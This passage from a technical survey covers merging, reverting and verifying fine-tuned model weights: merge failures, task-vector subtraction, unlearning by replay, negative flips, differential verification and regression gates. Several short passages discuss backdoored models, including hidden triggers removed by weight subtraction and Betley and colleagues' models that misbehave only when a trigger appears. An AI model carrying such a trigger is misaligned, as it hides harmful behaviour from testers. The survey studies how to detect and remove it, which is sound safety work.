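Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report the opposite: models trained by reinforcement learning merge badly. They used published models instead of training their own, and mostly merged two models for the same subject, mathematics. The table gives accuracies in per cent for one pair of each kind, all descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

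| Pair and test | The two models | Their average | Merged by plain averaging | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 87.3 and 90.8 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH | 72.5 and 80.1 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Supervised, GSM8K | 86.8 and 86.2 | 86.5 | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| Supervised, MATH | 71.5 and 45.5 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 71.5 |

Wu and colleagues compare the merged model's score with the average score of the two models it came from. By that measure, the supervised pair gained 13 points on MATH, a set of harder problems. But one of those models had lost much of its ability in fine-tuning, and merging only brought the score back to the base model's level. The gain on GSM8K is real. The reinforcement-learning pair did fail, as its merged model scored below the base on both tests.

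The proposed explanation is that separate runs of reinforcement learning find different shortcuts to the same skill, and averaging the models may break both shortcuts. The weight differences of two such models were nearly at right angles in every layer. But right angles alone can't explain the failure, because the weight differences in the earliest successful merging experiments were nearly at right angles too.

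Differences in design explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues combine different skills and measure how much of each survives, while Wu and colleagues mostly combine two solutions to the same problem and test whether the result matches them. Ren and colleagues also control the base, the data and the training, whereas Wu and colleagues note that matching published pairs are hard to find.

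One of Wu and colleagues' merges doesn't fit this explanation. It combined a mathematics model and a coding model, the kind of merge that worked for Ren and colleagues. With plain averaging, the merged model scored 15.2% on a coding test, compared with 36.6% for the coding model and 32.9% for the mathematics model. This is a single pair of small models, with 1.5 billion weights each. Some of the scores also look unreliable. The unmerged coding model solved 57% of the MATH problems but under 5% of the much easier GSM8K problems, which suggests trouble with the format of its answers. The cause of the disagreement will remain uncertain until someone merges both kinds of pairs from the same controlled training runs.

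Wu and colleagues' figures are slight further evidence against sign conflict as a predictor of failed merges. Among three pairs of small mathematics models, the easiest to merge had the fewest opposing changes, at 0.56% of all weights. But the failed merge of mathematics and coding models had a rate of only 1.92%, lower than the 6.48% and 6.84% of the other two mathematics pairs.

### From a warning to a conflict marker

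Lee and colleagues' score is a single number for the whole merge, so unlike Git's conflict markers, it doesn't show where two changes clash. The formula does give a value for every weight, and a program could use those values to list the layers with the most disagreement. But in their repair, one threshold for the whole model worked as well as a separate threshold for each layer, so knowing where the disagreement was brought no measurable benefit.

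Cao and colleagues' method can identify an adapter that contributes to a merge conflict. In one group of eight adapters, one task lost 70.8% of its performance after merging with TIES, and the hidden states of that task's model were unusually far from the others'. When they replaced that adapter with more compatible ones, the worst loss in the group fell to between 17.8% and 19.1%. A team can use the method to decide which change to leave out, but not to work out how to keep it. With only two models, the distance between them is the same for both, so it can't show which one to leave out.

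A warning can still be useful if it doesn't locate the conflict. Schesch and colleagues' formula for merge tools counts a silent failure as $k$ times as bad as a reported conflict. Without a warning, Lee and colleagues' 22 merges contain seven silent failures, for a total of $7k$. The warning turns five of these into reported conflicts, for a total of $5 + 2k$, which is lower whenever $k$ is above 1. This comparison slightly overstates the score's benefit, because the threshold was partly based on the same merges. A reported conflict is also harder to resolve here than in Git, since nobody can open the weights and write a third version by hand. The team has to drop a contribution, weaken it or train again.

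Collapse is also the easiest failure to notice without a forecast, because merging takes little computing and a few ordinary questions are enough to reveal a loss of 20 or 30 points. It is harder to notice when a merged model keeps its general ability but loses part of one contribution, and Lee and colleagues' results don't address this case. The best forecasts of such gradual losses are Zhou and colleagues', which are moderately accurate and apply to image models. A team that has merged a medical and a legal model still has to test the result on medical and legal questions to find out which abilities it kept.

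## Experiments on undoing one change among several

Suppose a team merges a medical and a legal change, trains the merged model further on customer questions, and then discovers that the medical change gives dangerous advice. The team has three ways to undo it:

- **Restoring** loads a checkpoint from before the medical change. The old model comes back exactly, but the team loses everything it did afterwards. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update this way in April 2025.
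- **Unloading** removes an adapter from a frozen base. This is exact too, provided that nobody trained anything else while the adapter was loaded.
- **Subtracting** takes the stored weight difference out of the current weights and leaves the later training in place. Only this operation corresponds to a revert in Git.

### Why later changes depend on earlier ones

In the earlier example with three weights, subtracting one group's difference gave exactly the other group's model because both groups had trained from the same base. This fails if one group trained on top of the other's change. For example, suppose a network has the output $f = w_1 w_2$ and both weights start at 1. Group A wants an output of 2 and raises $w_1$ to 2. Group B starts from that model, wants an output of 3, and raises $w_2$ to 1.5.

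| Model | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After change A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After change B | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After subtracting A | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The subtraction removes change A exactly, but it leaves an output of 1.5, which neither group wanted. Raising $w_2$ by 0.5 added 1 to the output when $w_1$ was 2, but adds only 0.5 now. Starting from the base, group B would have needed to raise $w_2$ to 3. The stored differences don't contain that number, so the team would have to train change B again to find it.

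Code reverts can fail in the same way. Suppose one commit raises the shop's shipping charge from 5 to 8, and a later commit in another file adds a free-shipping voucher worth 8. Git reverts the first commit without reporting a conflict, and every voucher is now worth 3 too much. The voucher's author could have avoided this by setting its value to `shipping` instead of 8. No similar fix was available for Group B, because $w_1$ always multiplies the effect of $w_2$.

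### Removable modules

One way to avoid the problem is to leave the shared weights alone. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes keeping each learned behaviour in a module that developers can load and unload, typically a low-rank adapter. The paper measures how well an undo works by

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{base},\ \text{model after the undo})}{D(\text{base},\ \text{changed model})},$$

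where $D$ measures how far two models' output probabilities differ. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Unloading a module scored 1 at every model size tested, while models with directly changed weights scored 0.

This comparison reveals little about the two approaches. Unloading restores the same frozen weights, so its score has to be 1. The directly changed models failed because the experiment kept no copy of the old weights, though developers ordinarily keep one. The results for those models are also inconsistent, since one table gives a recovery of 0 and another gives 10–40%. Konduru did not test combinations of modules, and the proposal has no mechanism for resolving conflicts between them.

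*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested adapters in combination. Several simulated users took turns correcting a robot arm, and each user had a separate adapter that changed only during that user's sessions. Deleting one user's adapter cut the arm's success rate from 76% to 2%. The base model was intact, but each adapter had learned to work with the others. A team can prevent this by training every adapter on the base model alone, but later adapters then cannot build on earlier ones, and loading several at once can cause the same interference as merging.

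### Subtracting a skill from a robot

Robot control is a demanding test for subtraction, because small errors in movement can add up until the robot fails. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their main model had learned ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, in a simulator. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model, computed how its weights differed from the base model's, and subtracted that difference from the ten-task model. They then tested all ten tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

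At full strength, the subtraction had three kinds of outcome:

- For five tasks, the robot nearly or completely lost the target skill and kept an average of 58% of its usual success on the others.
- Three tasks survived the subtraction, two of them with a success rate of 100%.
- For the remaining two, the robot lost the target skill and nearly all the others as well.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted the strength for each of the five tasks in the first group and repeated the tests from new starting positions. The robot never succeeded at the target task. On the other nine tasks, it kept between 4% and 78% of its usual success, depending on which skill they had removed, averaging 52%. In four of the five cases, the robot completely lost at least one other skill.

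For the drawer task, which had the mildest side effects, they compared subtraction with other methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the target task. Gradient difference does the same while also training the model on the tasks it should keep.

| Method | Drawer task | Average of the other nine | Worst of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 0% | 73.9% | 35% |
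| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the task | 0% | 95.6% | 85% |

Subtraction takes less than a second and needs no data once the difference exists. The retrained model lacked this skill without doing worse at the others, so the damage came from subtraction. Removing a second skill did much more damage. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two differences one after the other at full strength, the robot failed all four tasks they tested, including one it had still performed perfectly after the first subtraction.

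The angle between weight differences did not explain the damage. The differences were almost at right angles in all four sets of tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, yet average success on non-target tasks ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. The clean cases came almost entirely from the main set. All tests were in simulation, and the full ten-task comparison used a single training run.

These experiments tested whether subtracting a separately trained weight difference from the ten-task model removes one skill and leaves the others intact, and this worked only partly. This is a weaker claim than being able to undo a recorded step in the model's history, which the experiments didn't test because the model had learned its skills together.

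### Replaying the later training

Ideally, reverting a change gives the team the model it would have had without that change. Many removal methods that are faster than retraining use only the data the model should forget. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods cannot, in general, produce that model, because their outcome depends on the order of the original training.

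The single-weight model from the training-order calculation shows why. Training on tasks A and B left its weight at 0.10 or 0.09, depending on the order. Suppose someone removes task B from both models by gradient ascent with the same step size of 0.1. Each step increases the weight's distance from B's best value by a tenth, so the gap between the two models also grows by a tenth per step. After enough steps, the two models are too far apart for both to match the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear models with many weights, where the gap in predictions eventually grows exponentially.

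Researchers also fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same procedure each time to make the models unlearn one dataset. The effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by over 20 percentage points between orders. The models usually forgot the dataset most slowly when they had been trained on it last.

*Form and Function* (2026) reports that recent data are easier to remove than old data. This seems to contradict the result from Yu and colleagues, but they measure how fast the unwanted answers become less likely, while *Form and Function* measures how close the model gets to the state it would have reached without the data. Among the practical methods in *Form and Function*, replaying a stretch of later training came closest to that state.

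Replay restores a checkpoint from just before the unwanted change and repeats all later training without it. Programmers can do the same in Git by rebasing a branch and dropping one commit. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that replay can be exact for a language model with 2.8 billion weights. The training program had logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. The replay replaced the removed examples with blank entries, so everything else happened at the same point as before. The resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run without the examples.

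In tests on a smaller model, closing the gaps by regrouping the remaining examples gave different weights. So "the model trained without these examples" doesn't refer to one set of weights unless the team also specifies how to run the training.

Replay requires the team to set up the log before training starts, keep suitable checkpoints, and use the same hardware and software. If the removed examples are scattered throughout the training data, the replay must repeat almost all the training. A separate fine-tuning stage is easier to remove, but the team must still repeat all the training that came after it.

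Replay also reuses the later training data, which the unwanted change may have influenced. Pathak and Krishna could test this because their users were programs. They removed one user from the history, reran all the other users' sessions from the start, and compared the resulting robot with the one replay produced. They judged the difference against the distance between two runs that differ only in their random seeds.

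When users corrected the robot by taking full control, replaying the other users' sessions in order ended 0.9 times this distance from the target, which is as close as training noise allows. Training on the same corrections in one mixed pass ended 1.3 times the distance away. In another test, the users only nudged the robot, so that the recorded correction was

$$a = 0.7\,a_{\text{robot}} + 0.3\,a_{\text{user}}.$$

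Here $a_{\text{robot}}$ is the movement the robot would have made and $a_{\text{user}}$ is the one the user preferred. In this test, replay ended 1.5 times the distance away and kept too much of the removed user's influence, because the other users' corrections contained habits the robot had learned from that user. A programmer has the same problem when reverting a faulty function that colleagues have already copied elsewhere. These effects are small, since even the robot that kept all of the user's influence was only 1.0 to 1.75 times the distance away.

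Reinforcement learning of language models probably has this problem too. Once the unwanted change is in the model, that model writes the answers used in all later training, so replaying those answers could bring part of the change back. The team could have the model write new answers during the replay, but this would take more compute.

### Estimating the difference again

A stored difference can become outdated as training continues, so some methods work out what to subtract from the current model. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, do this for image classifiers that should forget a group of classes, such as all trees. Their method has three steps:

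1. Run the current model on images to forget and images to keep, and find the main directions in each layer's inputs for both sets.
2. For each layer, find a small weight change that captures what the layer does with the "forget" directions but responds little to the "keep" directions.
3. Subtract a multiple of that change from the current weights.

The second step looks for the change $\tau_F$ that minimizes

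$$\lVert(\tau-\tau_F)P_F\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\tau_F P_R\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert\tau_F\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is the difference between the current and starting weights, and $P_F$ and $P_R$ pick out the directions to forget and the directions to keep. $\lambda$ sets how much it matters to protect the directions to keep, and $\gamma$ sets how much it matters to make a small change. If a direction to forget overlaps with the directions to keep by $\sigma$, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap, the exact solution includes a share $1/(1+\gamma+\lambda\sigma^2)$ of it. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, the solution includes all of a direction that only trees use and a fifth of one that trees fully share with other classes.

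The table shows the results of removing five classes from a classifier trained on 100, averaged over three groups of five. For the second row, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the images to forget, then subtracted the resulting change in weights.

| Method | Accuracy on removed classes | Accuracy on kept classes | Accuracy on test images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the classes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | not given |
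| Subtracting a fine-tuned difference | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 4 s |
| Unmerge, fastest version | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 8 s |

Unmerge's results came close to those of retraining, and even its slower versions took no more than 105 seconds on one processor in the main tests. But it requires examples of what to keep as well as what to forget, which someone who only has the weights may lack. It also removes whole concepts, not individual examples. When the researchers tried to remove half of the images of each tree class, accuracy fell equally on the other half. They tested language models only once, in a preliminary experiment. The image classifier had learned all its classes together, so the experiment does not show how well Unmerge removes a change that later training has built on.

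Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, also estimate the difference from the current model. They take an image classifier trained on corrupted data, briefly train it on more examples with the same kind of corruption, and subtract the resulting change in its weights. This nearly eliminated the effect of hidden triggers, which are patterns in an image that force a particular answer, with little loss of accuracy. It also recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels in the training data. Triggers may be easy to subtract because each is one consistent pattern with little connection to the rest of the task.

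### Checking a revert in the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that an edit can remain in the weights after its effect has largely gone, so checking the weights may not be enough to confirm a revert. They edited five language models, either to weaken a safety-related habit or to shorten the answers, and then trained them further on ordinary data. Only about 0.1% of that data worked against the first edit.

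Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the first edit's effect on average, and in one model the old behaviour returned completely. The edit itself remained almost intact in the weights, where training reversed an average of 0.4% of the change in the edited direction's strength across both edits and all 20 training runs. Recovery in the weights had no statistically significant correlation with recovery in behaviour. Reinforcement learning on other data removed only 2% of the first edit's effect, so the result depends heavily on what the later training rewards. Glass and colleagues did not identify how the models recovered the old behaviour.

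The two-weight network shows one way this can happen. Suppose an edit lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0.5, which halves the output to 0.5. Later training brings the output back to 1 by raising $w_2$ to 2. The edit is still in place, since $w_1$ is still 0.5, but its effect has disappeared. Reverting the edit would now raise the output to 2, twice the original value.

Comparing a model's weights with those of a retrained model doesn't show whether it has forgotten a class either. In the Unmerge experiments, the weight changes of two models retrained separately without the tree classes had a relative difference of about 0.72. The original model, which still recognised trees, differed from a retrained one by 0.75, and so did the model that had forgotten trees after Unmerge.

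Behavioural tests are more informative, but their results can become outdated. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearned knowledge can return after a little further training. When Wang and colleagues retrained their edited robot model on the drawer task, it succeeded in 85% of attempts after 250 steps, while a model that had never learned the task still failed every time. Subtraction had suppressed the skill without erasing everything the model had learned about it. A team that continues training after a revert therefore has to test for the withdrawn behaviour again.

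## What tests and formal verification can certify about a merge or revert

A certificate for merging a medical and a legal change would have to show that each change works on its own questions as it did before the merge and that everything else stays as it was in the base, as weight disentanglement requires. A certificate for reverting the medical change would have to show that the dangerous advice is gone and that everything else, including the legal change and the later training, is intact.

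"Everything else" is the hardest part to check because a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with length, and that a checker with access only to inputs and outputs may have to try every text in the worst case.

Somebody also has to decide which answers count as the same. Almost any change to the weights slightly alters next-token probabilities on almost every input, so a rule that allowed no differences would reject nearly every merge. Rewording a recipe is probably fine but changing its oven temperature is not, and nobody can write down such judgements for every possible text.

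Code tests also try only a few inputs, and the generated unit tests for semantic conflicts missed most of the real conflicts. But a programmer can generalise from a passed test by reading the code. `total(10)` and `total(20)` run the same lines, so a correct result for one is good evidence about the other, and an exception for large orders would be visible as an `if`. A neural network has no such visible boundaries between the inputs it handles correctly and the ones it doesn't. Raffel's proposal to test every change on dozens of tasks therefore samples the model's behaviour, and conclusions drawn from that sample are statistical.

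### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose a merged model fails on a share $p$ of requests. The probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. After 3,000 passes without a failure, the model may still fail on one request in 1,000, which is 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million passes without a failure. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

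The bound applies only if users' requests resemble the test requests. For example, some of Betley and colleagues' models misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the request. If one request in a million contains the trigger, 3,000 randomly chosen requests have a 0.3% chance of including it. The bound is still correct for the average request, but a user whose work involves the trigger will see the failure often.

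The tests must also be independent, so thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions provide less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. The team must not have used the tests to choose the merge. If the team tries twenty merging coefficients and keeps the one that passes every test, luck may explain part of the result, and the team needs fresh tests to find out.

### Losses behind a rising average

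Most benchmarks report accuracy, which can rise even as a model loses many correct answers. Here is an example with 1,000 questions:

| | New model correct | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

After a merge or revert, accuracy on a 1,000-question test can rise from 90% to 91% even though 40 answers that used to be right are now wrong. Researchers call these negative flips. The same one-point rise could come from 10 gains and no losses, so a team has to compare the two models question by question to tell these cases apart.

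Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, made this comparison for successive releases of open language models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some of their results, where MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice exam questions and HumanEval a set of programming problems:

| Update and test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's correct answers | Lost after the update |
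|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MATH | +23.6 | 1,139 | 228 (20.0%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | +18.3 | 67 | 17 (25.4%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

The Mistral update looks like a small improvement, but the new model failed more than half of the questions the old one had answered correctly. Some of these changes don't reflect a lost ability, because each model answered each question only once and some of the old model's correct answers were probably lucky, especially on multiple-choice questions and problems near the limit of what it could solve. The study covers only developers' own updates, not merges, but averages can hide losses from a merge in the same way.

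Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that a particular answer had flipped. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence distinguished a lost answer from a kept one 82–85% of the time. But in practice nobody knows which questions the old model would have got right, and without that information the figure fell to 59–63%. No signal was best for every task and update.

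Developers can also train a model to avoid negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier methods that either train the new model to imitate the old one or combine the answers of several models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a method that preserves the margins between the scores of the classes an image classifier already knows, because smaller margins make flips more likely. That link supports the concern from the CLIP experiments, where undoing part of a change reduced the margins without affecting accuracy. Plain averaging and task arithmetic have no training step that could protect the margins.

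### Interference that depends on the prompt

The wording and format of the tests can also determine whether a merge looks clean. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, trained adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, using three random seeds for each task, and merged them in pairs. They predicted each merged model's scores for the next token by adding up the separate effects of its two changes, as in the interaction formula for hidden states. They turned the predicted and the real scores into probabilities, and defined the interaction ratio as

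$$R = \frac{\text{distance from the merged model to the prediction}}{\text{distance from the merged model to the base}}.$$

Both distances are averages over 60 prompts of one kind and 36 combinations of strengths for the two changes. The researchers scaled all the weight differences to the same length so that larger changes would not make a pair seem to interfere more. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, combining a code adapter with a random change gave a ratio of 0.1–0.5%. On code prompts, combining the code adapter with a mathematics adapter gave 2.5%, and combining it with a safety adapter gave 8.5%.

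The table shows how many percentage points higher the ratio was for code with safety than for code with mathematics:

| Type of prompt | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | not tested |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | not tested |

Interference therefore depends on the inputs as well as the pair of tasks. A team that tested the 1.5-billion-weight model only on mathematics would have seen no difference between the two merges. The gap on code and instruction prompts also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest model instead of using adapters.

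Before training adapters for summarization and translation, they predicted which pairs would interfere more once those adapters were added. Averaged over all prompt types, all eight comparisons between high-risk and low-risk pairs matched the predictions. On code prompts alone, only four did, and on mathematics prompts, three. Because the pairs share adapters, the eight results are not independent, and under the test they used, even a perfect score had a one-in-twelve probability of occurring by chance.

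The most important result for testing comes from one set of 60 public coding prompts, presented in three ways:

| Format of the prompts | Extra interference, code with safety (points) |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 6.9 |
| Template used to train the adapters | 0.3 |
| Chat template the adapters had never seen | 12.5 |

Tests in the training format would have shown a clean merge, even though the merged model still had the interference on raw prompts. The interference also appeared under the unfamiliar chat template, where the researchers had expected it to be hidden. Running the programs that the models wrote was also inconclusive. The difference between the two merges was 4.1 points on one coding benchmark (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6) and close to zero on another.

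Zhu's companion paper on merge collapse explains that the training template makes each adapter's own effect much stronger. This increased the denominator of the ratio about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction itself did not shrink. For example, an interaction of 0.002 gives a ratio of 8% with the first denominator and 0.6% with the second. The template doesn't always hide interference, though. When Zhu merged six adapters instead of two, the ratio in the training format rose from 0.3% to 82%.

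A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. It measures departures from simple addition at the first token, and Zhu and colleagues found that removing the interaction did not repair collapsed models. A service that puts every request into the training template has good reason to test in that template, but a clean result in one format is weak evidence about others. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend testing on raw prompts of the kinds the model will receive in use, and comparing the merge with another merge that shares one of its adapters.

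### Safety lost while knowledge scores hold

Tests can also miss a loss if they measure the wrong ability. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merges between base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction-tuned versions had further training to follow requests and behave acceptably. Each version's share of the merge varied from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to around the base models' level of 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. Testing only hazardous knowledge would therefore have missed the loss of safety training that affected what the models wrote.

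The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe as the base. But a service that replaces the instruction-tuned model with the merge could still become less safe. The claim that the merge is at least as safe as the base also needs testing, because collapsed merges of other models performed well below their base models on ordinary skills.

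A merged model can pass a safety test and still have lost some of its safety training. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that some answers from models merged by ordinary methods stayed below a toxicity classifier's threshold even though other measures showed drift away from the safety-trained model.

Merging can preserve safety training while destroying another ability. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful prompts and another to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, then merged the two with four operators. Refusal survived every merge, but the ability to classify was largely lost. The paper attributes this to the larger weight difference for refusal, which was four to five times the size of the one for classification in each layer. A team therefore has to test both contributions, including the one that seems more robust.

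### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification can cover every input in a region with one proof, as SafeMerge does for Java methods. Differential verification applies this to two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a base model and a merged one. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, set out to prove that

$$|f'(x) - f(x)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

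where $f$ and $f'$ are the two networks, $X$ is a region of inputs and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference.

Calculating each network's output range separately can greatly overstate how much two networks differ, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. If $f(x) = 2x$ and $f'(x) = 2.1x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, the outputs lie between −2 and 2 for $f$ and between −2.1 and 2.1 for $f'$, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The real difference is $0.1x$, which is never more than 0.1. When Paulsen and colleagues gave two existing tools a pair of identical networks, neither tool could prove that the networks agreed, and one was still running after several hours.

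ReluDiff tracks the difference itself through both networks, one layer at a time. If a layer has weights $W'$ in one network and $W$ in the other, and receives the values $z'$ and $z$, then

$$W'z' - Wz = W'(z' - z) + (W' - W)z.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's weight difference. The relu steps are harder because relu bends at zero, so the tool may have to use a looser bound where a value could be positive or negative. If the final bound is too loose to prove the claim, the tool looks for a counterexample, then splits the input region into smaller parts and tries again. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading digits and recognising human activity. No other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) later tightened the bounds.

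A small numerical difference can still change a decision. If one network scores two classes 0.51 and 0.49 and another scores them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) therefore also studies whether two networks always choose the same class. It proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm becomes impractical as the networks get larger. It adds that two networks usually don't agree everywhere in a large region of inputs, because removing weights from a network always changes some decisions. Merging is likely to change some decisions too.

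The tool VeryDiff can check the weaker claim that the new network chooses the same class as the old one wherever the old one is confident, say by at least 90%. This is closer to what a team wants from a merge, since it allows changes where the old network was unsure. But the check relies on the old network's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong.

These methods still work only on small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) builds on VeryDiff to compare one network's answers to two slightly different inputs, which also requires following two calculations at once. The resulting tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLU units in a layer, or six layers of 50, while the previous method handled 15 units in total. Tools that check a single network near one input can handle larger networks. *Architectural Backdoors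 in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for verifiers at roughly 10 million weights, which is 700 times smaller than a language model with 7 billion. Beyond that limit, verifiers run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools for larger networks usually give up completeness, which means they can fail to prove a property that holds, although any property they do prove holds. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for one narrow behaviour, closing quotation marks. The proof applies to a specially constructed component, not the model's original mechanism, and only to a declared set of prompts. The paper gives a counterexample from outside that set.

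Even with faster tools, verifying a merge would require a formal way to tell whether a question is medical, legal or something else, because that determines which model to compare the merge with. An engineer can describe a region of aircraft speeds and distances as numerical ranges. Nobody has a comparable description of all medical questions, so a verifier could not select the right comparison for a given text.

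### Gates that reject an update

Without a proof, a team can still refuse updates that fail a fixed rule. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, present a system that repairs small deployed models. A language-model agent studies the model's errors, assembles new training data, trains a new version and tests it. The system looks for the version $\pi$ with the best score $f(\pi)$, subject to

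$$r(\pi) \le 2,$$

where $r(\pi)$ is the number of questions in a separate regression set that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The limit on lost answers therefore applies however much the score improves.

In one test, the system raised a model's accuracy at recognising what users wanted from 84.9% to 99.3%. Across seven scenarios with simulated usage records, it never lowered performance, while simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. The gate is only part of the reason, because the system also selects its training data and mixes in old examples to prevent forgetting.

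Atreja and colleagues chose to limit the number of previously correct answers an update can lose, rather than the percentage, because a percentage would allow more losses on a larger test set. Their rule is therefore stricter on larger test sets. An update that loses 2% of previously correct answers passes about two times in three with 100 regression questions, and practically never with 1,000.

The rule suits a model with one narrow job. It would have rejected all five main updates in Sheng and Lu's results on all six benchmarks, since even the smallest loss was 10 answers. One of those updates, from Gemma 1.1 to 2, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 35.6 points. A team with a general model has to accept some losses and decide which ones matter, perhaps with a strict limit for safety questions and a looser one for trivia.

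*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) describes a selection rule that returns the base model instead of a doubtful merge, which it did in 68 of 525 evaluations. The paper counts a merge as a regression if it scores below the base on either of its two tasks, however much it gains on the other.

Operators who keep the old model available can choose which version handles each request. Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the best of three cases, this recovered 5 of 17 lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it brought no overall gain because the old model also missed some questions the new one would have answered correctly.

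Another option is to limit what an update can do. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* adds the ability to decline a question without retraining the model that answers. The update can withhold a correct answer but cannot replace it with a wrong one. The paper sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many correct answers the update withholds on separate test images.

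A gate for a revert needs two sets of questions, one to check that the withdrawn behaviour no longer appears and one to check that correct answers stay correct. Some questions belong in both sets. For example, the team may want to remove a dangerous dose from a medical answer but keep the correct diagnosis. A single right-or-wrong score cannot check both requirements for such a question. The first set can cover only bad advice that the team has already found or thought to look for.

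## Version-control tools for weights and a deployed update that was withdrawn

In his essay, Raffel called for a version of Git that works on weights, and in 2023 he and eight colleagues released one. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) describes the extension, which lets programmers use ordinary Git commands on a checkpoint. Kandpal and colleagues write that other tools of the time couldn't merge two people's work and treated a checkpoint as one large file, so changing a few weights took as much storage as replacing the whole model. People had already published more than 10,000 variants of a single language model, BERT, and Kandpal and colleagues wanted to make it possible to combine that work.

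### How Git-Theta stores a checkpoint

Git-Theta builds on Git LFS, an extension that keeps large files outside Git and leaves a small text file in their place. Git LFS stores a complete new copy whenever a file changes. Git-Theta instead splits a checkpoint into parameter groups, each of which is typically one weight matrix or one list of biases. When a programmer adds a new version of the model, the tool takes four steps:

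1. It loads the checkpoint and lists its parameter groups.
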